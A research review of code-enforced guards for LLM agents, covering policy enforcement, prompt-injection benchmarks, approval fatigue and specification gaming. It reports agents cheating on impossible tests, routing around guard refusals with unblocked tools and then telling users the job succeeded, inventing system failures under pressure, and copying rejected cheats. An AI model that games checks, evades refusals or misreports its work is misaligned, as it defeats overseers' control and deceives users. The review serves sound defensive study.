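To find out how many requirements code could enforce, Hong and colleagues examined three narrow agents: an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for electronic medical records. The benchmarks for the first two come with written policies. For the third, the researchers had language models generate a policy, partly through an automated hazard analysis. They excluded policy sentences that only gave information or asked for something outside the agent's control, which left 126 requirements.

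Code could enforce 93 of these 126 requirements (74%): 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records. Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93. The most common kind compares a tool call with the company's records before the tool runs, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Other simple checks reject a call in the wrong format, require the user's confirmation, or replace the agent's wording with a fixed message. The other five requirements, all medical, needed rules about the order of calls or the flow of information.

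Code could not enforce four kinds of requirement:

- Style, such as staying neutral when discussing a patient.
- Not inventing information.
- Following a set order in conversation, such as asking for a customer's details before the trip's details.
- Common sense, such as offering compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it.

An engineer can sometimes replace such a requirement with a cruder one. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". Code can check this rule easily, but the agent would have to refuse a customer who writes "I want my money back".

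The 74% figure gives every requirement equal weight, and over 40% of the requirements come from a policy that models wrote. Hong and colleagues consider the figure a lower bound, since other engineers might find ways to enforce more. The figure is weak evidence about prompt injection, because these policies mostly concern what a company allows its customers and staff to do. Tracking where data came from may matter more when an attacker can write to the agent.

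### Why blocking a call can help an agent finish

People often object that guards make agents less useful. Hong and colleagues tested this by running the three agents with and without checks in code. All the agents had the full policy in their prompts.

| Agent | Model | Runs breaking a checkable rule, no checks | Task success, no checks | Task success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
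| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks in place, no run broke these rules, but the design guarantees this because the same checks define a violation. Task success rose in every case. The increases for the car and the medical records are too large to put down to chance, but those for the airline could be chance because that test had only 50 tasks.

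Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, explain how a block can help. In the same airline benchmark, the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids. If the agent cancels a booking that the customer had no right to cancel, the tool reports success, the agent tells the customer that all is well, and the database is wrong. In 78% of failures by GPT-4o-mini, a small model, the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error. A check before the change blocks it and returns an error message with the reason, so the agent can try something else.

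Reddy and colleagues wrote four checks that read the database but never change it. They block a cancellation that the fare rules do not allow, a wrong baggage charge, a change in the number of passengers, and any change to a record that the agent has not yet read. Over 250 runs, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. When the researchers repeated the test with 750 new runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it completed correctly on all five attempts rising from 8% to 26%. A larger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test.

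Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked something. In one of them, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one. Reminding the model of the rule would probably not have helped, because the model was relying on the customer's false information, while the check read the facts from the database.

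A deterministic check can also be badly written. The baggage check blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were part of the correct solution. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, none of which were part of the correct solution. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation check with nearly all of the improvement, but removing it from a set of five checks lowered success by only about two points, so its contribution is uncertain. They also tested the checks on the same 50 tasks they used to write them.

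A refusal does not always lead to a better attempt. In one task the agent kept running into the same check and failed all five times.

The benefit disappears when the tools already enforce the rules. In the benchmark's retail section, a forbidden cancellation returns an error and changes nothing. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with extra checks, but the drop was within the range of chance and came largely from a bug in one of the checks. Reddy and colleagues advise companies to skip the guard then, or to put the rule in the tool itself.

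### Rules that models write from a manual

Writing every check by hand takes time, so several groups use language models to translate a company's written policy into code, as MENTOR does with manuals. Software can check the form of the resulting rules, but nobody has a reliable automatic test for whether a rule matches what the policy's author meant.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate policies into Cedar, an access-control language from Amazon Web Services. One model drafts the rules. An ordinary program then checks that they are valid Cedar, match the agent's real tools, do not contradict each other and can each have an effect. The only check that the rules preserve the policy's meaning is a comparison with the original text by other models, which can be wrong.

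A published rule's meaning can shift when another team implements it. Hong and colleagues' code checked whether a patient existed in the medical database before it accepted a new entry. Mondl and colleagues worked from recordings and could not query the database, so their rule checks whether the patient came up earlier in the same session. Both rules are sensible, but an agent can satisfy one and break the other.

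Mondl and colleagues applied their Cedar rules to recorded runs of the medical benchmark, including some in which Hong and colleagues' checks were already active. In 86 of those runs, the agent tried to change a record during an ordinary task, and the Cedar rules would have blocked 85 of them. Mondl and colleagues take this as a sign of better coverage, because Hong and colleagues had implemented only 23 of the policy's 88 rules. Two of the Cedar rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change, and an agent that never asked did break the policy.

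But a guard that blocks nearly every change in ordinary work may also be too strict. A recording cannot show whether the agent would have asked for confirmation and then finished the task, and Mondl and colleagues did not measure task success. They work for Sondera, which makes the guard software they used.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives the model less freedom. The model chooses from a fixed list of conditions, such as "the user has not been authenticated", and names the tools that each condition should block. It reads the policy five times, and the system keeps the rules that most readings support. An ordinary program compares the rules with the list of tools and their arguments.

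A retail policy, for example, required the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have moved forward. The program removed those two tools from the rule. It also repaired rules that required confirmation before the agent looked something up, and removed rules about arguments that a tool does not have.

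Defects of this kind appeared in 37% of the 79 draft rules for the airline and 13% of the 53 for the retailer. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a separate set of drafts, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work at all. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

A rule can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Yu and colleagues report three examples:

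- A telecom policy said to check that a bill was overdue before asking for payment. The model's rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are legitimate.
- "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that also blocked cabin upgrades, which the policy allows. The researchers' own hand-written rules contained the same error.
- A policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had asked for that title and those participants. The rule checked only that the user had asked for some change, and an attacker's event got through.

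Yu and colleagues found the telecom error by applying the rule to old conversations from an unguarded agent. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. This test needs no language model, but it finds only rules that block far too much. It did not flag the airline rule, and it cannot detect rules that are missing or too weak.

### How translated rules performed in narrow jobs

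Despite these errors, the finished rules prevented most violations. With Gemma 4, an open model, the share of changes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Yu and colleagues counted violations using a separate set of hand-written rules that covered only part of each policy, so violations of a clause missing from both sets would go uncounted. Airline task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. This increase could be due to chance when measured on single attempts, but it was clearer when the agent had to succeed two to four times in a row. Retail task success hardly changed.

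These gains partly reflect how the airline benchmark measures success. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, the guard let through 28 changes in 250 runs, and 117 runs succeeded, so at least 89 of the successful runs changed nothing. For many of these requests, the right outcome is an unchanged booking, which a guard makes more likely by blocking forbidden changes.

Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline and retail policies into rules for FORGE, which can also check what happened earlier in a session. To catch translation errors, they check that every requirement has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy text. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded.

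| Model | Airline, no guard | Airline, FORGE | Retail, no guard | Retail, FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Average | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

Nearly all of the airline gain came from tasks where FORGE blocked at least one call. The average cost per run rose by less than 4%.

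Four groups have reported higher success on this airline benchmark, but they all used versions of the same 50 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across four separate benchmarks would be. Gains were small or absent in the retail results, which suggests that the airline benchmark may be unusually favourable.

FORGE did clearly improve compliance in a different kind of job. Palumbo and colleagues tested a group of agents that assess whether a type of drug is linked to a health problem. The policy required a supervisor's approval before an agent read the US drug regulator's label data. The agents broke this rule in all 15 runs without FORGE, making 40 unapproved requests in total, and in none of the 15 runs with it. A blocked agent received an explanation, asked for approval and tried again. All 30 runs reached the correct answer, and the average time rose from 59 to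 67 seconds with FORGE.

### The cost in open-ended work

On AgentDojo, whose tasks include reading mail and acting on messages, the same system reduced task success much more. Palumbo and colleagues' baseline, a GPT-4o agent reminded of the user's request after each batch of tool results, completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks, and 14.1% of attacks on it succeeded. When FORGE enforced rules about where each value came from, attack success fell to 0.9% and task success to 62.5%. With FIDES's stricter policy, which blocks consequential calls once untrusted text has entered the conversation, attack success was 0.6% and task success was 33.2%.

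Yu and colleagues found that the downside of the rules depends heavily on the kind of work. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings and had a model translate them.

| Setting | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, guard | Ordinary tasks, no guard | Ordinary tasks, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
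| Bank | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses in the travel and bank settings are within chance, but those in the other two settings are not. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to whether the user names the target of an action or the agent has to find it by reading. Their central rule allows the agent to act only on recipients, links and files that the user named, with an exception in the bank setting for people the user has paid before. When the user asks for a particular hotel, the rule does no harm. But on Slack, a user might ask the agent to summarise the article that Bob posted and send it to the team. The link is only in Bob's message, so the rule blocks it, just as it would block an attacker's link.

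The bank also has one such task. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the payee's account number appears only in that file. The guard blocks the payment to the attacker, but it also blocks payment of the real bill.

The attack success rates of zero call for some caution. Yu and colleagues chose some of the conditions and checks with these settings in mind. In 8 of the 288 attacked banking runs, the agent also made an injected payment to someone the user had paid before. The rule permits such payments, and the benchmark does not count them as successful attacks. The researchers work for Corners, a company that has not released the guard's code.

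Even AgentDojo may understate how much defences reduce an agent's usefulness. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. For example, to pay a bill from a file, an agent can decide in advance to read the file and then send the money. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan will therefore score well. AgentDojo's documents also contain few helpful instructions, so a defence loses little by ignoring every instruction it finds.

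Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks about shopping, software projects and daily life. The average task takes 7.1 steps and offers 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. In every task the agent must revise its plan as it works and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a checkout page may tell it to log in first. A plan written before the agent saw the page would not include that step, and a filter that removes instructions would delete the instruction to log in.

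Li and colleagues judged none of the nine defences in their main comparison fit for real use. Some let too many attacks through. CaMeL and DRIFT, which depend on an initial plan, lost most of their usefulness. Progent did badly because it is hard to write accurate permissions for a large set of tools. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies for each setting. They also found that users fully specify only 18 of the 60 tasks. Another 30 leave a value for the agent to find, and 12 leave the choice of action open.

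Every AgentDyn task requires a change of plan, so the benchmark is probably harder on fixed rules than most people's daily work is. AuthGraph's small loss on it with GPT-4o suggests that an external check need not severely impair an open-ended agent, though AuthGraph relies partly on a language model's judgement.

### Why narrow and general agents give opposite answers

An airline can write a rule once because its policy is the same for every customer and depends on facts in its own database, such as the fare and the time of booking. The tool calls that the rule blocks are usually ones the airline never wants. What a general assistant may do depends on what its user wants that day, and often on facts in text that other people wrote. A rule can only approximate the user's wishes, for example by letting the assistant act only on things the user named. Such a rule prevents the assistant from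 doing its task when the user has asked it to read the text and find what to act on.

The two groups of benchmarks also measure success differently. In the airline tests, a forbidden change counts as a failed task, so a correct block can raise the score. In AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, there is nothing harmful to block, so the guard is more likely to interfere with the task than to help.

A company can apply stricter rules to some of an assistant's actions than to others. Yu and colleagues' results suggest strict rules for payments, passwords and bookings, where the user usually names the target, and a different approach for messages and links.

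### When the rule asks a person

Many of these rules work by asking someone to confirm an action. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the rule requiring the customer's confirmation accounted for 61% of the guard's 226 refusals in the airline test and 84% of its 208 refusals in the retail test. Language models played the customers in both tests, and they do not get tired or impatient as real users do, a problem Anthropic found with Claude Code's permission requests.

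*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of the 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 of the 105, the request did not show what the action would do. For instance, approving a routine-looking request to run an installation script allows whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products show only the raw command, which people without technical training usually cannot judge.

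Users could instead write their own rules in advance, but this may protect them less than approving actions one at a time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that compared the two approaches. Among the first 94 participants whose results counted, people's own policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach, meaning actions beyond what the task needed. Only 16 of these participants wrote policies, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

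Approving each action was not very safe either, since people in that group approved 40% of the overreaching actions in the requests they saw. People who had written policies approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the policies affected which actions reached them.

Fewer approval requests would help if the remaining ones concerned actions that matter. Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan, or automatically approve actions inside a sealed environment. Automatic approval works only if someone has set up the environment correctly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether an action can be undone and asking for extra confirmation when it cannot. It also warns developers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because the approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure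 to deliver.

Some participants in that study said their agents had done more than they asked without exceeding any permission. According to the study, agents also look for another route after a user denies a request. This persistence helps a blocked airline agent find a permitted solution, but it can also lead an agent to find another way to do what the user has just refused.

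## Whether rules stop specification gaming

Blocking a payment that a stranger asked for doesn't interfere with the user's task, because the task never needed that payment. In specification gaming, however, the shortcut serves the agent's own goal, so after a refusal the agent still has the same reason to look for another shortcut.

### A rule removes actions and leaves the goal as it was

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare two reward functions, one that captures what people want and a proxy that the agent tries to maximise. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a learned policy π earns on average under the true function, and J₂(π) the total it earns under the proxy. The pair is hackable, relative to a set Π of learned policies, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that:

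J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy score and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the proxy gives a point only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic is worth one point to the owner and one under the proxy. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen is worth two points to the owner and none under the proxy, so the worse result scores higher. If the proxy also counts the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, it never scores a worse result above a better one.

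A rule in code reduces the options open to an agent but does not change how those options are scored. The rule solves the problem if it leaves no pair of options in which the worse one scores higher. If even one such pair remains, the agent can still raise its score by doing worse work. A rule can also remove honest options, and the highest-scoring option left may then be worse than the one the agent would have chosen without the rule.

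Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, there is almost always some pair of policies where the one that scores higher on the proxy scores lower on the true reward function. The only exceptions are a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true function does, and the trivial case where one function gives every policy the same score. The result holds even among policies that score well on the proxy. Banning an action everywhere generally leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, so the theorem still applies. If the set of policies is finite, a useful proxy that cannot be hacked always exists, but the developer's current proxy may not be one.

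Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a pair of policies even if no realistic training process would find them, so a hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. They also conclude that developers have to limit either the possible policies or the optimisation to prevent reward hacking, which is an argument for restrictions. The theory does not predict how often a particular rule will fail.

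*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the reward is wrong from cases where the environment has too few constraints. A wrong reward generally needs replacing, while a loose environment needs bug fixes or extra constraints. A rule layer adds constraints, so it should work best when the reward is right and the agent has found a loophole that an engineer can close. The paper calls the boundary between the two cases fuzzy.

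### Where a fixed restriction worked

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents cheat on programming tasks that have no honest solution. It takes tasks from existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer is 2 but the altered test expects 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the written instructions, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any agent that passed had cheated. On 349 tasks based on real software bugs, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong, and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other.

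Zhong and colleagues then restricted access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, because Claude models cheated mainly by editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 used four kinds of cheating, each accounting for more than 14% of their cheats, and the read-only rule blocked only one kind. Both models could still, for example, write code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer.

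Hiding the tests worked better because every kind of cheating depended on knowing what the tests expected. But honest programmers use that information too, which explains why hiding the tests also made legitimate work harder.

Letting agents end a task by asking for human help also reduced cheating. On the contradictory tests, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Stricter wording in the prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating on a set of shorter problems from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. All these models are now old.

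*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested nine newer models on 20 tasks from large open-source projects such as Linux, with three attempts per task. The agents had no network access and could not change any files, and Gui had removed all later versions of the code, so the official fix was unavailable. Nearly every model looked for it anyway, usually starting in the project's history and sometimes going on to search the rest of the disk, but no model got around the restrictions.

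Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. It triggered Gui's criteria on only one task, where inspecting the installed software was a reasonable part of the job. Some of the other models' searches may also have been ordinary engineering, so Gui's counts could be too high. Gui believes that the models learned to search for answers in training environments that leaked them, but the experiment does not test this explanation. It also included no GPT models.

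Gui saw few attempts to cheat on easy tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating in ImpossibleBench on tasks whose original versions were easy. The difference probably comes from how the tasks were designed. An agent can solve Gui's easy tasks honestly, but none of the altered tasks in ImpossibleBench has an honest solution. Cheating on a complex ImpossibleBench task still requires the agent to understand the code.

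Such restrictions can make a benchmark score more meaningful. Gui cites a report by the coding-tool company Cursor that most of one leading model's successes on a benchmark came from retrieving the known fix. The model's score dropped substantially once Cursor blocked access to the project history and the web.

### When an agent works around a refusal

An agent can obey a guard on every call and still defeat the purpose of the guard's rules. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) studied this with no attacker present. In each of 43 simulated scenarios, the guard refused the agent's first call with a message that policy forbade the action, but a second tool, which no rule covered, could achieve the same result.

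On ordinary requests, the nine models used the second tool after 3% to 30% of refusals. Lian and colleagues then added one sentence of troubleshooting advice to the refusal, of the kind developers write to help an agent when a tool breaks. With this advice, seven of the nine models reached the forbidden result in 46% to 100% of runs. Across all nine models, agents still bypassed 62% of refusals that concerned high-risk actions, such as turning off a user's multi-factor authentication.

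The other two models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek Flash, mostly did not follow the advice. They also gave up more often when a tool really had broken and they should have switched to another.

A smaller test used real software. The user asked the agent to put a customer list in a folder from which an outside company collected files every night, and the guard blocked the usual tool for moving files there. GPT-4o-mini stopped in all ten runs without the advice, but with it put the file in the folder in nine of ten, using a tool that neither the rule nor the advice had mentioned. It then told the user that the job was done. When the researchers extended the rule to every tool that could write to the folder, no file reached it in 60 runs, although the agents kept trying.

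The original rule was too narrow, and many real rules are similar. Lian and colleagues collected public policy files for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, and found that 437 of the 468 rules against shell commands matched a particular command or pattern. A rule against the result would be safer, but the guard would have to detect every call that produces it.

The study also tested two changes to the guard with four of the models. Removing the advice from refusals, but keeping it for technical faults, lowered the workaround rate on high-risk actions from 63% to 18%. Agents recovered from real faults about as often as before. The rate fell to zero when the guard also recorded each forbidden result and blocked any later call that would produce it. This follows from the design, because the simulation identified those calls for the guard. The study used low-cost models, some with reasoning turned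 off, so stronger models may behave differently.

The wording of a refusal therefore involves a trade-off. In the airline study, an error message that gave a reason helped the agent find a permitted solution. *KAIJU* (2026) argues that such messages also teach the model where the rule's limits are, and its system, which plans calls before the guard checks them, returns only a generic error. But in Lian and colleagues' tests, agents treated a failure with no stated reason much like a broken tool and switched to another. In an ordinary agent loop, a vague refusal could therefore lead to more workarounds than a clear one that offers no advice.

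Other measurements of how agents respond to blocks vary widely. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents under strict security settings, and a third of the trials (675 of 2,051) hit at least one block. Trials that hit the block on network access averaged 10.5 refusals. Some may have come from software that automatically retries failed connections, so the number is weak evidence that the agents were trying to get around the rule. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents behind a gate and found attempts to cross it in 5 of 90 steps. All five came from one agent, and the gate blocked them all. Whenever the gate closed off the path a task needed, the agents stopped and reported the refusal.

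### When the rules leave no honest option

*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a case in which a rule held but the agent lied about why it could not help. When a user pressured a banking agent built on GPT-4o during a test at J.P. Morgan, the agent displayed error messages for software failures that had not happened.

The researchers built agents for five divisions of a bank. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer, and a fixed rule blocked what the customer wanted, such as viewing a bill. The agent's instructions told it to help and to stay in character. The researchers then raised the pressure in stages and removed the agent's options for replying honestly one by one. The agent lost access to the billing data, and could no longer step out of character, cite company policy or, near the end, take back an earlier claim.

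The agent invented no system failures in 420 turns at the five lowest levels of pressure. Instead, it disclosed information from its prompt, stepped out of character or referred the customer elsewhere. After the researchers removed the data and the option of stepping out of character, it began to invent causes, such as a slow transfer between two systems that its prompt never mentioned. The researchers then ran eight longer sessions of 60 turns each, four at this level and four at a higher one. The agent invented failures in six of the eight sessions, in 14 of 240 turns at the lower level and 71 of 240 at the higher.

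The prompts used by Rodríguez and colleagues encouraged the behaviour they call spontaneous. Before the agent invented anything, its instructions allowed it to offer plausible explanations and hinted at strategies of this kind. At the higher level, the prompt also included fragments of error messages, which the agent completed. In one of the six sessions, the agent invented only one failure. The study covers one older model from one company, and the researchers say that newer models may behave better.

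They also inserted the correct billing figures partway through some conversations. The agent used them if it had not yet invented anything, used them only partly if it had done so once, and ignored them if it had done so twice or more. The agent may tend to stick to a false story, but the evidence for this is six single trials.

One objection is that the agent was just making mistakes, as language models often do. Rodríguez and colleagues reply that ordinary mistakes would not appear only after the honest options had gone. This is reasonable, but each level of pressure also added new instructions, so the experiment does not fully separate the two causes. They also argue that companies often impose similar restrictions and that bank systems fail. They do not know whether real conversations last long enough for the problem to appear.

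The compliance division's agent invented nothing at the level where the other four divisions' agents did. Its formal style let it say that it was not authorised to comment, which gave it an honest way to stop, like the request for human help in ImpossibleBench. A rule layer could offer the same option by providing a standard message for requests it has to refuse.

The guard in these experiments controlled the agent's actions but did not check whether its statements were true. False statements can also undermine a guard that relies on them. For example, an agent in the MENTOR tests invented an urgent reason for a business-class flight.

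### Gates that a single score can mislead

Some guards judge an action by a number, such as a total risk score. An agent can game such a guard unintentionally by proposing actions until one passes. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulated power grid with overloaded lines that take several actions to fix. At each step, the agent can make up to three proposals, and the guard simulates each one before deciding whether to allow it. The paper describes the guard as part of a search, because the guard's criterion determines which proposal takes effect.

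One study compared several gates on three scenarios, with 21 runs for each gate. A gate that accepted only a complete repair never succeeded, because no single action was enough. Of the gates based on total overload, the best succeeded in 9 runs. A gate that checked each line separately and allowed no new overloads succeeded in all 21.

The total overload can fall even when an action makes one line much worse. Suppose two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, and an action changes this to 19 and 0.1. The total falls from 20 to 19.1, so the gate accepts the action even though one line is now almost twice as overloaded. Accepting it also ends the search for a better action at that step, and the grid can get stuck in a state that the agent cannot repair.

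Zhou and colleagues prove that changing the formula for the score does not solve the problem. For example, one grid might have a single line overloaded by 2 units, while another has that line and a second line each overloaded by 0.9. Each grid is better than the other on one line. But any single score must rank one grid above the other or rank them equally, so the gate will allow a move in at least one direction. Moving from the first grid to the second creates a new overload, and moving back makes an existing one worse.

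The practical difference was smaller on the full set of 24 scenarios, where the gate based on the total succeeded in 96 of 120 runs and the line-by-line gate succeeded in all 120. The line-by-line gate also needs an accurate simulator, which exists for a power grid but not for the effects of an email. The proof is still a reason to be cautious about any guard that combines several kinds of harm into one number.

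### Rejected cheats that other agents copy

Rejecting a cheat keeps it out of the finished work, but other agents may still learn from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with newer models on programming problems from ImpossibleBench. One test in each problem was wrong. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

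Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted. When Vaid gave agents no example but told them that the check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. Both groups had the same rule against cheating, so the difference came from knowing what the check accepted.

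In another experiment, a reviewing model read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Another 172 agents then saw the cheats with the reviewer's verdicts, and 59 of them cheated too. The reviewer was a learned judge, but it missed only one cheat, so a more accurate guard would hardly have helped. The next agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. Deleting rejected work from the shared record might stop the copying, but Vaid did not test this.

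When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came before any acceptance. In one test with an unlabelled cheat, an early warning reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. In a different experiment, where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

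The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid suggests that differences in training may explain this, but tested only one Anthropic model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

Undesired behaviour has also spread between agents in less controlled settings without an attacker, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

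### Whether a block makes the failure visible

Supporters of rule layers can reply that a block is useful even if the agent then tries something else, because the guard records the attempt for a person to investigate. This is a good argument for actions the rules cover. An agent that tries to edit a read-only test leaves evidence that it would otherwise have cheated this way. The record can also trigger an automatic response. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, Claude Code counts refusals in each session and goes back to asking the user after a certain number.

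But a workaround that uses only permitted calls does not trigger another refusal. In Lian and colleagues' test with the customer list, the log contained one refused call followed by a permitted one. In all nine successful workarounds, the agent told the user that the task had succeeded and did not mention the refusal. An operator reading the log would have to notice that the two calls had the same effect, which the guard had failed to recognise.

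A person or another model can look for gaming in the rest of the agent's work, but this is less reliable. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models check full transcripts of cheating. The models detected 86% to 89% of cheats on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on larger software tasks. In one case, one model accepted the agent's excuse that its code had to stay compatible with older versions.

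Logs can also contain too many refusals for anyone to investigate. A third of the trials in *Permission Denied* hit at least one block, so an operator would need some way to separate deliberate workarounds from ordinary errors.

A guard's log is most useful for checking what the agent says. If the banking agent blames a system failure but the log shows that a rule blocked the request, the explanation is false. Rodríguez and colleagues propose using a second model to compare an agent's claims with the real state of the system, though they have not tested this. For a simple claim, such as whether a payment went through, ordinary code could make the comparison and show the user the recorded result next to the agent's message.
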